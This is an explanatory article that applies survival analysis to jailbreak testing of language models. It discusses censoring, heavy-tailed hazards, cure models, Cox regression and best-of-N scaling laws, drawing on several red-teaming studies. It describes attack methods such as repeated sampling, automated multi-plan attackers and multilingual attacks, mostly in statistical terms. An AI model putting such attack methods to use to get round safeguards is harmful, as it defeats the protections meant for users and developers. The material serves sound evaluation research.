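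This exponential fits badly. It estimates survival at 7 hours as 0.91, compared with 0.57 on the Kaplan-Meier curve. Four of the five discoveries came in the first 7 hours of a test, although those hours make up only 55 of the 370 hours of testing. The discovery rate was 0.073 per hour in the first 7 hours and 0.003 per hour afterwards. A falling hazard would produce this pattern, whether because the weak models were jailbroken early and only stronger ones remained, or because the testers ran out of good ideas.

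The Weibull and Lomax distributions both allow for a falling hazard, and each can be fitted with the same division if the hours are replaced by units that accumulate more slowly as the search goes on. For the Weibull, a test lasting t hours counts as t^k units, and the rate per unit is 5 divided by the total. For the Lomax, it counts as ln(1 + t/λ) units, and 5 divided by the total is α. A computer tries different values of k or λ and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. The best-fitting Weibull has k = 0.48 and b = 102 hours, and the best-fitting Lomax has α = 0.24 and λ = 2.3 hours.

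| Estimated survival | 7 hours | 30 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | ln L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-Meier | 57% | 43% | 43% | no estimate | no estimate | |
| Exponential | 91% | 67% | 26% | about 1 in 700,000 | practically none | −26.5 |
| Weibull | 76% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 0.01% | −23.8 |
| Lomax | 72% | 53% | 40% | 23% | 14% | −22.6 |

The exponential is a Weibull with k = 1, so the two can be compared directly. If the hazard were constant, the Weibull would fit this much better only about 2% of the time, according to a large-sample rule that is rough for ten models. This is fair evidence that the pooled hazard falls.

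There is much less evidence about how fast the hazard falls. A common way to compare families of distributions is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. *Generalized Linear Models for Flexible Parametric Modeling of the Hazard Function* gives it as −2 ln L plus twice the number of parameters, with lower values preferred. The AIC is 49.3 for the Lomax, 51.7 for the Weibull and 55.0 for the exponential. The Lomax has the lowest AIC, but the data are only about three times as probable under it as under the Weibull. At the times in the table up to 100 hours, the two curves are at most about 4 percentage points apart. At 10,000 hours they differ almost a thousandfold, and the mean wait is 225 hours under the Weibull but infinite under the Lomax.

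Testing more models to the same limit would help, but slowly. In the earlier three-curve example, the two heavy-tailed curves had 11% and 9% of searches still without a jailbreak after 100 hours. It would take more than 700 searches to have a 50% chance of detecting that gap from the number of survivors at 100 hours. Differences in the first few hours are easier to detect but provide little information about late discoveries.

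*Generalized Linear Models for Flexible Parametric Modeling of the Hazard Function* warns that AIC measures fit to the observed data, and that nobody knows whether a model that fits those data well will also extrapolate well. Health economists still have to extrapolate, because they need mean survival times for new treatments whose trials end while many patients are alive. They commonly combine criteria such as AIC with a judgement of which curves are plausible, according to *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment* (Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard, 2020). For jailbreaks, that judgement would rest on knowledge of the safeguards and the attackers, because the observations end too early to correct it.

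### Searches that find nothing at all

When a test produces no jailbreaks, the Kaplan-Meier curve stays at 1 and the estimated rate is zero. An upper limit on the rate is more informative. Under a constant hazard r, the chance of getting through T hours without a discovery is exp(−rT). This drops to 5% when rT equals ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is

r ≤ 3/T

After 300 hours without a jailbreak, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.01 per hour, and at that rate half of all searches would succeed within 69 hours. In general, after T hours without a jailbreak, we can conclude only that the median wait is longer than about 0.23T.

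In Topol's experiment, Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 withstood all 20 prompts in a category called general harm, each tried ten times. If every try has the same chance of success, we can be 95% confident from the 200 failures that this chance is below 1.5%. It is safer to let the chance vary between prompts and treat the 20 prompts as a random sample from the category. If S(10) is the share of such prompts that would last ten tries, setting S(10)^20 equal to 0.05 gives a 95% lower limit of 86% for that share, compared with the 100% in Topol's table.

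If all the models have the same constant hazard, 2,000 hours of searching one model without a jailbreak gives the same upper limit on the jailbreak rate as 100 such hours on each of 20 models. If the hazard differs between models or changes over time, the long test provides little evidence about other models, and the 20 short tests don't establish what happens after 100 hours.

A developer may want the chance that a model will hold for the next month, and a limit on the rate doesn't supply one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out this chance for safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls, that has run for a time without failing. They let a gamma distribution, with parameters α and λ as in the earlier mixture, represent an observer's beliefs about the unknown rate before the test. Each quiet hour adds one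 to λ, as before, so after T of them the chance of lasting t more again follows a Lomax curve:

P(t more quiet hours) = ((λ + T)/(λ + T + t))^α

To represent an observer with no useful prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini treat every rate as equally likely in advance, which corresponds to α = 1 and λ = 0. The chance of lasting another t hours after T hours without failure is then T/(T + t), so the chance of lasting another T hours is one half. A model that has withstood 1,000 hours of attack has a 91% chance of withstanding another 100, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers without prior knowledge would need to watch an aircraft system run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

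The probability of one half depends on the prior. If the observer gives more weight to very low rates, with a density proportional to 1/√r, then α is 0.5 and the chance of another T hours rises to 71%. A density proportional to 1/r, another traditional way to express ignorance, gives no usable forecast when there have been no failures. Littlewood and Strigini call their own flat prior rather unrealistic, but they argue that such details cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that feasible testing can support and the reliability people want to claim.

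A strong enough prior can support a claim about times much longer than the test, but the conclusion then comes almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the median time to failure is a million hours. In one of their examples, this person must have believed before testing that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

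Such a belief might come from the developer's record with earlier systems. Suppose each project succeeds with the same unknown probability, and all values of that probability were equally likely at the outset. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, the next project succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last four models all met some standard of resistance, the fifth would meet it with probability 5/6. Even this estimate is generous to the developer, because it assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones and that attackers have not improved.

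### When the reason for stopping matters

All these estimates assume that a model whose test stops at hour 20 faces the same hazard afterwards as the models still under test at hour 20. When this is false, the censoring is informative. The assumption can hold even if the stopping times depend on the discoveries. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (2025) gives the example of a medical trial that ends once a set number of events has occurred. A jailbreak contest that closes after the fifth find is similar. The organisers decide when to close it using only the discoveries already on record, so the closing time gives no further information about how close the remaining models were to being jailbroken.

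The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that models whose searches stop early would have been jailbroken at the same rate as those still being tested. This assumption fails if testers give up on models that seem too hard to jailbreak. The estimate then applies the rate of the weaker models that remain to the stronger ones that were dropped, so the survival curve is too low and very long times to jailbreak look rarer than they are.

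A company causes the opposite error if it withdraws access after a tester reports a partial success. The withdrawn model may have been close to being jailbroken, but the rest of the survival curve is estimated from the stronger models still being tested, which makes it too high.

The survival estimate is also too high when people find jailbreaks but don't report them, because their searches are recorded as censored rather than successful. The error is larger if observers still believe months later that the model has not been jailbroken, because those months also count as survival time. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers have a motive to wait for more capable models. Unreported jailbreaks of this kind could make a light-tailed distribution of waiting times look heavy-tailed.

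Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated how large such errors can be. In one example, five equally common groups had failure rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. When the groups most likely to fail were also the most likely to leave observation, the Kaplan-Meier method estimated survival at 31% at a time when the true figure was 20%. When the groups least likely to fail left fastest, the estimate was 9%. About two thirds of the subjects were censored in both cases. Across many examples, Slud and Rubinstein found noticeable bias only where heavy censoring coincided with a strong link between leaving and failing. The bias is therefore less of a concern for many medical studies than for jailbreak tests, where heavy censoring is normal and the people who decide when to stop can see how the attack is going.

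The times alone can't show whether failure (a jailbreak) and censoring (a search ending without one) are related. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that whenever they are related, some model in which they are independent would produce exactly the same observations. In Tsiatis's example, the true hazard is a constant 0.1, but an analyst who wrongly assumes independence would calculate a rising hazard of 0.1 + 0.02t, even with unlimited data. The analyst would put survival at time 10 at 14%, when it is actually 37%. The apparent shape of the hazard, on which the argument about heavy tails depends, can therefore result from the way searches end.

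One response is to calculate how wrong the curve could be. Slud and Rubinstein use a ratio ρ, the hazard of models whose tests have already stopped divided by the hazard of those still under test. A value of 1 gives the Kaplan-Meier curve, a value above 1 means the stopped models were easier to jailbreak than the rest, and a value below 1 means they were harder. When one of n models still under test is jailbroken, a model whose test has already stopped survives that moment with probability (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ).

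For the ten invented models, only the tests that ended at 4 and 20 hours affect the estimate at 30 hours. The first of these models has to get through the discoveries at 6, 7 and 30 hours, and the second only the last. Adding them to the three models known to have lasted gives

S(30) = (1/10) × [3 + (6/(6 + ρ)) × (5/(5 + ρ)) × (3/(3 + ρ)) + 3/(3 + ρ)]

| Assumption about the two interrupted models | Estimated survival at 30 hours |
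|---|---|
| Neither would have fallen by then (ρ = 0) | 50% |
| Half the hazard of the others (ρ = 0.5) | 46% |
| Same hazard (ρ = 1, Kaplan-Meier) | 43% |
| Twice the hazard (ρ = 2) | 39% |
| Both fell immediately (ρ infinite) | 30% |

With ten models, the range from 30% to 50% is narrower than Greenwood's interval. With 1,000 models in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 3 percentage points either side of 43%, but the range would not change. A large dataset can therefore give a narrow interval around a wrong estimate if the reasons tests stopped were recorded carelessly.

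The range narrows if testers record why they stopped and how far they had got, because analysts can then compare models that were at the same stage. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* (2025) notes that adjusting for such factors makes independence more plausible, although the data still cannot confirm it. Explanatory variables and a restrictive enough model can sometimes overcome Tsiatis's obstacle, as *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) showed for two standard families, including proportional hazards. The conclusion then depends on the model being right.

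Experimenters can prevent the problem if they control when to stop. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* sets the number of responses to draw for each prompt before drawing any. The number can depend on the prompt's content but not on the responses. Because the researchers know each prompt's chance of receiving a long test, they can give extra weight to the long tests that happen, so that these also represent similar prompts with shorter tests. They use the weighted results to set a lower bound on how many responses a new prompt will take to produce an unsafe one, designed to hold for, say, 90% of prompts. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the hazard, but the method doesn't estimate how far above the bound the number might be.

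### Models that might never be jailbroken

Some censored models might hold for ever. Medical statisticians allow for this with *cure models*, in which a share p of patients will never relapse. Applied to jailbreaks, the simplest version is

S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t)

where S₀ is the survival function of the models that can be broken. On the ten invented models, a cure model with a constant hazard for the breakable ones fits best when p is 44% and that hazard is 0.098 per hour. Its AIC is 48.7, slightly better than the Lomax's 49.3. The same ten results are therefore about equally consistent with 44% of models being unbreakable and with every model eventually falling.

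After 100 hours of searching, a model that will never be jailbroken cannot be distinguished from one that will be jailbroken at hour 5,000. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) write in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that estimating p, the share that will never be jailbroken, requires observing for long enough that every breakable case would have failed. Heavy-tailed distributions have no such time, so in practice analysts accept that a small share of breakable cases will not yet have failed. The tutorial describes a procedure called RECeUS, which accepts a cure model if it has a better AIC than ordinary models, p is above 2.5%, and the estimated survival of the breakable group at the end of the study is less than 5% of overall survival.

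The ten invented models pass all three tests. The last figure is about 0.01%, but only because the fitted formula uses a constant hazard for the breakable models, so hardly any of them would last 100 hours. If their hazard instead falls over time, as in a Lomax distribution, many of them could still be among the survivors.

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, note that stopping too soon often makes the estimated cured share too high. They also calculate how much longer a study should run, by solving S₀(t) = ε for a small tolerance ε. Their formulas are for the Weibull, but the method works for other distributions. If half of the breakable models fall within 10 hours, these are the times needed before only 5% or 1% of them remain:

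| Distribution of the breakable models' waits | 5% remain | 1% remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 43 hours | 66 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 187 hours | 441 hours |
| Lomax, α = 1 | 190 hours | 990 hours |
| Lomax, α = 0.5 | 1,330 hours | 33,330 hours |

An analyst therefore needs to know how the tail behaves before deciding whether the test was long enough to measure the unbreakable share. A flat stretch at the end of the curve is weak evidence. *Long-Term Tail Modeling in Survival Analysis via Extended Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2026) points out that it may only reflect limited follow-up. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later date. Cure models fitted to the earlier data sometimes gave meaningfully different mean survival times from those based on the later data, and nobody could have predicted whether the estimates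 would rise or fall.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues advise researchers to ask subject experts first whether a cure is plausible. For jailbreaks in general it seems unlikely, since Anthropic considers full robustness probably impossible and the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it examined. A looser definition, like the one their tutorial uses for studies of death, is easier to defend. Nobody is literally immune to death, so they count people as cured if their hazard becomes negligible after enough time. An unbreakable model could likewise mean one that will probably not be jailbroken while it is in use.

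Some statisticians try to estimate p even when the observation period was too short, by extrapolating from the latest recorded events. *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation* (2025) does this separately for Weibull, log-normal and Pareto (power-law) tails. The remaining error depends on how many breakable cases outlast the study, so it is smaller for Weibull tails than for Pareto tails.

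## Survival curves from experiments with a few attempts

Two studies from 2026 avoid informative censoring by setting a limit of ten attempts for every attack in advance. Topol repeated each prompt word for word, while *Helpful to a Fault* used an automated attacker with a new plan each time. No attack ends before its tenth attempt unless it succeeds, so the Kaplan-Meier curve is the share of attacks that have not yet worked, and it ends at one minus the ordinary success rate. The curve adds only the timing of successes, and the meaning of that timing depends on whether the attempts are identical.

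### The same prompt, ten times

Topol took 60 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. The three models tested were small and ran on a laptop: Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Each attempt started a new conversation, and a larger model judged the responses. The counts in the table's last two rows follow from its percentages.

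| | Phi-3 Mini | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that worked within ten tries | 52% | 10% | 7% |
| S(5) | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| S(10) | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Jailbreaks in tries 1 to 5 | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks in tries 6 to 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Topol compared the curves with the log-rank test. At each try, this test calculates how many jailbreaks each model would be expected to have if all the prompts still being tested faced the same hazard, then adds up the differences from the actual counts. Phi-3 was clearly weaker than Llama (statistic 24.9) and Qwen (31.2), with p-values below 0.0001. Llama and Qwen did not differ detectably (0.49, p = 0.48). Topol also ran nine comparisons within categories and reports that Qwen resisted general-harm prompts better than Llama, with no jailbreaks to Llama's four (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, since nine independent tests of identical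 models would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

Topol describes Phi-3's hazard as decreasing and the other two as largely constant. Six jailbreaks of Llama and four of Qwen are too few to establish the shape of either hazard. Phi-3's average chance of a jailbreak per try fell substantially, from about 11% over the first five tries to 3% over the next five. If all 60 prompts had been equally effective, about 15 of the 34 left after five tries would have worked by the tenth, but only 5 did.

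According to Topol, Phi-3 has a "vulnerability window" in tries 1 to 6, when its safeguards weaken, and resetting the conversation during that window could help. But every try in the experiment already began with a reset, so a given prompt had the same chance of working on the tenth try as on the first. The pooled hazard fell because the easy prompts worked early and were then no longer counted, which is the sorting effect described earlier.

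Some of this sorting is visible in the categories. Misinformation prompts, the most effective against Phi-3, made up a third of the prompts at the start but only 5 of the 34 left after five tries. If each category had kept its early rate, 11 or 12 of those 34 would have worked by the tenth try, instead of the 15 expected without sorting. Differences between categories therefore explain about a third of the shortfall. Chance and differences between prompts in the same category account for the rest.

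The mistaken reading leads to poor advice. Topol suggests that a model like Phi-3, with a high success rate but a rapidly falling hazard, may suit brief, monitored interactions, but Phi-3 is most likely to fail in the first few tries. Limiting retries would help any of these models, whatever the shape of the pooled hazard, because a prompt with a 5% chance of working per try has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

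The reported medians seem to leave out the censored prompts, which hides the difference between the models. Phi-3 and Llama both have a reported median of 2 tries, even though the log-rank test shows a clear difference between them. Phi-3's Kaplan-Meier median must lie between the sixth and tenth tries, because S(5) is 0.57 and S(10) is 0.48, while Llama does not reach a median within ten tries. Llama's reported median of 7 tries on misinformation comes from a single successful prompt.

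Errors by the judge could account for some of the rarer jailbreaks. Its labels matched human ones in 76.5% of 749 test cases, differed in 17.1% and were inconclusive in the rest. Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely, because the run ends at the first response the judge labels a jailbreak. If the judge mislabelled 1% of safe responses, 9.6% of completely ineffective prompts would seem to work within ten tries. That is about the success rate recorded for Llama, and more than the rate for Qwen.

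### Ten different plans

*Helpful to a Fault* tested AI agents on 176 prompts built from 44 harmful tasks. The automated attacker tried up to ten plans for each prompt, with up to ten turns of conversation per plan, and stopped at the first success. The share of English prompts on which the attacker had not succeeded after ten plans ranged from about 15% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next to about 71% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

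Because the plans differ, the hazard for a single prompt can itself change from one plan to the next, and it can rise if a later plan suits the target better. A falling pooled hazard could come from sorting, from worsening plans or from both. Running the same plans in random order would help to separate the two, since a plan's position would then be unrelated to its quality.

To summarise a curve in one number, the study adds up the share of prompts jailbroken within one plan, within two, and so on up to ten. It calls the total the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. A prompt jailbroken on the first plan counts ten times, one jailbroken on the tenth counts once, and one never jailbroken counts zero times. If half of a model's prompts were jailbroken on the first plan and the rest never were, the score would be 5. If the same half were jailbroken only on the tenth, the score would be 0.5,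 even though the success rate is 50% in both cases. Because the measure stops at the tenth plan, it requires no assumptions about later plans but contains no information about the tail.

The study also asks whether attacks in some languages succeed sooner than others. It uses the Cox model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972 and which medical researchers use widely to compare treatments. The model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on known characteristics x, here the language of the attack:

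h(s | x) = h₀(s) × exp(βx)

The baseline h₀(s) can have any shape, because the method never has to estimate it. Whenever an attack succeeds, the analyst asks how likely it was that this attack, out of all those still running, would be the one. For attack j, that chance is

exp(βx_j) / (sum of exp(βx_k) over every attack k still running)

The baseline hazard appears in every term, so it cancels. Suppose one English and one Telugu attack are still running, and the Telugu hazard is r times the English one. If one of them succeeds, the probability that it is the Telugu attack is r/(1 + r). The best estimate of β is the value that makes the observed sequence of successes most probable.

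*Helpful to a Fault* stratifies its model by intent, so each harmful intent has its own baseline and the model compares only attacks with the same intent. This keeps differences in difficulty between intents from shrinking the estimated language effects.

With English as the reference, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio on Qwen3-Next was 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu and 0.62 to 0.98 for Hindi. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the intervals for French (1.04 to 1.64), Ukrainian (1.11 to 1.79) and Urdu (1.18 to 2.08) were entirely above 1. No language differed clearly from English on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 1, while chance alone would produce about one such interval. These results don't consistently show the pattern found in earlier studies of chatbots, where languages with little training data were easier to attack.

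A low hazard ratio can reflect a model's lack of skill rather than strong safeguards. The conversation records suggest that Qwen3-Next took longer to jailbreak in Telugu and Hindi mainly because it used its tools badly in those languages. It often attempted the harmful task but failed to produce what the attacker wanted, so the attempt didn't count as a jailbreak. Judge errors are a less likely explanation here than in Topol's experiment. Human annotators checked 260 of the judge's decisions about whether the attacker had achieved a goal and found a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94, so the judge raised few false alarms and missed few successes.

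The Cox model assumes that each hazard ratio stays the same from the first attempt to the last, but evidence from a related problem suggests that this may not hold in long conversations. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long nine models kept to a correct answer when the user challenged it up to eight times, so the event was a changed answer rather than a jailbreak. The hazard ratios for several important characteristics of the conversations did not stay constant. Survival models that stretch or shrink the time scale, instead of multiplying the hazard, predicted survival better, with an error score of about 0.18 compared with 0.34 for the Cox models.

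Li and colleagues found that a sudden change of topic raised the hazard, while a large accumulated change seemed to lower it. They suggest that the models adapt. Selection could also explain the lower hazard, since conversations that last through many changes of topic may have been more robust from the start.

### Guarantees on a limited budget

A safety team may care less about comparing models than about how many attempts it will take to get an unsafe response to a particular prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* provides lower bounds on this number that 90% of new prompts should outlast. Checking a prompt can require a very large number of responses. If every response has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, the median wait is about 690,000 responses, and ten samples will almost certainly include no unsafe response.

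The method starts from a statistical model's prediction for each prompt and corrects it using a separate set of prompts. The researchers test only a random selection of this set, so they weight each result to account for the prompts they didn't test. If a prompt had a one-in-four chance of selection and fails before its bound, that failure counts four times. If too many prompts fail early, the researchers lower the bounds.

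The remaining choice is how often to check each prompt. Large weights make the result erratic, so the method keeps the average weight as low as the budget allows. Let f be the planned length of a prompt's test and π the chance of running it. The task is to minimise the sum of 1/π while keeping the sum of fπ within the budget. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π = c/√f

where c depends on the budget and π cannot exceed 1. A prompt that needs 400 responses therefore has half the chance of a test that a prompt needing 100 has, although it still uses twice as much of the expected budget.

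For the main experiment, the researchers generated about 30 million completions from a very small Llama model. The prompts came from a set of 99,442 sentences designed to measure toxicity. The event was a toxic completion, so most of the waits were not times to a jailbreak in the usual sense. The share of prompts whose waits exceeded their bounds stayed close to 90% at every budget tested.

The formal guarantee is weaker than that result. With n prompts for the correction and a largest possible weight of γ, the guaranteed share can fall below 90% by as much as

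√((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The experiment had about 20,000 prompts for this step. If the longest tests were ten times the average budget per prompt, γ would be 10, and with δ at 10% the guaranteed share would be only 75%. No bound can exceed the longest planned test, so the method can certify long waits only by paying for long tests.

The 90% also applies to all prompts together, not to any chosen group. If the tenth of prompts with the longest bounds all failed early and the others all held, the overall share would still be 90%. A developer therefore can't rely on the bounds for only the prompts that look safest. The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test, but attackers look for prompts that don't.

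These limits on test length are fixed before sampling begins. In *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), Feldman and Romano moved on to multi-turn attacks and proposed dynamic budget allocation. A follow-up by Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), describes how to revise both the budget and the bounds as results come in. It studies how many steps an agent needs to complete a legitimate task, but the same method could be applied to how many steps an agent takes before it behaves unsafely.

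As with survival curves, the simple ways of handling unfinished runs give biased results. Maor Lotan and colleagues note that counting every unfinished run as having exceeded its bound makes the bounds too cautious, while ignoring unfinished runs makes them too optimistic. Their method again decides at random whether to run each task as far as its bound. The probability of doing so can depend on all the earlier tasks but not on the outcome of the current one, so the censoring stays uninformative.

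The method also uses a prediction to fill in for tasks it doesn't run. Suppose it runs one task in four and predicts a 20% chance that a task will exceed its bound. It records 0.2 for each task it doesn't run. For each task it does run, it records 4 if the task exceeds the bound and 0 otherwise, then subtracts 0.6. Over four tasks, the three additions of 0.2 and the one subtraction of 0.6 cancel, so the result is unbiased even if the prediction is bad, though a good prediction makes it vary less. In experiments with 1,000 tasks and an average budget of 25 steps per task, the method came closer to its 90% target than weighting alone and gave tighter bounds.

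These are upper bounds, intended to cover the finishing times of 90% of tasks. A lower bound depends only on the early part of the distribution, where the first failures occur, but a 90% upper bound depends on the slowest cases. For jailbreaks, this means that no finite upper bound can be correct if more than 10% of prompts never work. Topol's results for Llama, where 90% of prompts had not worked after ten tries, would support a lower bound of a few tries but no upper bound.

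### After the tenth attempt

Ten attempts are enough to measure a high early hazard, distinguish Phi-3 from Llama, and show that some prompts work almost immediately. But the ranking of attackers or models can change as the number of attempts grows. *Fair ASR* (2026) compared eight automated attack methods on five models with up to 100 calls to the target. The strongest method ranked first throughout, succeeding on 40% of requests with one call, 84% with five and 92% with ten. Another method ranked eighth with one call, third with five and sixth with 100.

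Phi-3's results show that the first ten tries reveal little about the tail. Each row below describes a different population of prompts, in which each prompt has a fixed chance of success per try. All three populations match Topol's survival figures at five and ten tries.

| Prompts' chances of success per try | S(5) | S(10) | S(100) | S(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% of prompts have a 32% chance, the rest 1% | 57% | 48% | 19% | 0.002% |
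| Chances spread smoothly down to zero (beta distribution, parameters 0.24 and 0.85) | 57% | 48% | 28% | 16% |
| 54% of prompts have a 28% chance, the rest none | 57% | 48% | 46% | 46% |

The first population has a light tail, the second has a power-law tail with an index of 0.24, and in the third almost half the prompts never work. With 60 prompts, the three populations would produce between 9 and 13 jailbreaks on the first try, a difference too small to tell them apart. More prompts would give a more precise estimate of the early part of the curve. But a prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try still fails all ten tries 90% of the time, so ten tries can barely distinguish it from one that never works.

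## Whether the tail over thousands of attempts is a power law

Since 2024, researchers have attacked the same prompts up to 10,000 times each, which is enough to separate populations that look identical after ten tries. They disagree about the shape of the tail. Some report a power law, and others report a power law that turns into an exponential. In the newest analysis, the curve keeps steepening, so it has no fixed index.

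Their calculations start from the same assumptions. A program makes N random attempts at each prompt in a test set, and S(N) is the share of prompts still unbroken. The attempts are independent, and each prompt has its own constant chance p of yielding on any one of them. It therefore survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−Np) when p is small. If g(p) is the density of these chances across prompts, then

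S(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N g(p) dp

This is the sorting effect again, on an attempt clock, so the disagreement is really about how many prompts have chances close to zero.

### The first power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% of the requests had worked after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A hundredfold increase in attempts therefore cut the share of requests that had not worked only from 59% to 22%.

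They plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate against N, with both axes logarithmic, and found roughly straight lines for many models. In terms of survival, their formula is

S(N) = 1 − exp(−aN^(−b))

When few prompts are left, this is close to aN^(−b), a power law with index b. Earlier in the search, S falls less steeply than the plotted line. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average steepness between 100 and 10,000 attempts is 0.28 on their plot but 0.21 for S itself, so slopes from the two kinds of plot are not interchangeable.

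Hughes and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the final success rate, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low where the final success rate was high. The curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o also bent slightly downwards. Both results suggest a tail that thins faster than a power law.

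Two other curves flattened at large N, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to grading rather than to unbreakable prompts. Their program stopped attacking a prompt once the automated judge reported a success, but human reviewers later rejected some of those successes. Nobody knows whether more attempts would have broken those prompts, so their waits are right-censored.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why the average should follow a power law at all, when each prompt's survival falls exponentially. They confirmed the exponential fall prompt by prompt in the same data. As with hourly rates, the average can still follow a power law if the density of chances behaves like Cp^(b−1) near zero. Since only small chances matter at large N, the integral becomes

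S(N) ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) exp(−Np) dp = CΓ(b)N^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in N requires a density of this form. The density is flat just above zero when b = 1, but when b is below 1 it rises as the success probability approaches zero, so very hard prompts are concentrated there.

Their result explains why the unbroken share for Meta's Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every prompt had worked within the budget, so none had a chance of success near zero. Whether every prompt worked may depend on the grading, because Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 94% for a Llama model of this size. If a few prompts remain unbroken, their chances of success could be close to zero.

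Schaeffer and colleagues put all the prompts without a success into one bin, covering per-attempt success rates from 0 to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts. They then chose a distribution that puts the right share of prompts in that bin. This correctly treats the unbroken prompts as censored. But what happens beyond the last attempt depends on the distribution's shape inside the bin, which comes from the chosen formula.

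Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the density has this form. One is that benchmark builders deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty, and the other is that researchers pay more attention to data that follow a neat law. If the first is right, the index describes the benchmark as well as the model.

### Three formulas from 2026

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The integral then has an exact solution, which approaches a power law with index α:

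S(N) = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)) ≈ (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) × N^(−α)

The beta distribution does for attempts what the gamma distribution of rates did for continuous time. To forecast, Feng and colleagues estimate α from n attempts per prompt and extend the curve from the last observed point:

S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α

They used 100 attempts per prompt to forecast the success rate after 1,000, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes each prompt's true success rate equals its observed rate, which means it predicts that any prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

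The errors again lean one way, with fewer prompts surviving than Feng and colleagues had forecast in nine of the twelve cases and more surviving in only two. In the largest miss in percentage points, they forecast that 17.5% of prompts would remain unbroken, and 11.4% did. Errors that are small in percentage points can still be large in proportion. In another case they forecast 0.29% and the outcome was 0.03%, about a tenth of the forecast.

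Feng and colleagues say their fitted values are specific to the prompts, attack, model and judge they used. They also describe an extension in which a share of prompts has no chance of working, so S(N) levels off at that share, as in a cure model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) used this extension because many of its prompts never worked in 100 attempts and a single beta distribution did not fit the rest.

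Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for a minimum chance that every prompt exceeds. Write this minimum as 1 − exp(−μ), which is close to μ when μ is small. If the share of prompts within a small distance of the minimum shrinks like that distance to the power ν, then at large N

S(N) ≈ C × N^(−ν) × exp(−μN)

This is a power law when μ = 0. When μ is above zero, the log-log curve has steepness ν + μN, so the exponential part contributes more to the steepness than the power-law part once N passes about ν/μ. For example, if ν is 0.3 and the minimum chance μ is 0.1%, the curve resembles a power law at first but becomes mainly exponential after about 300 attempts.

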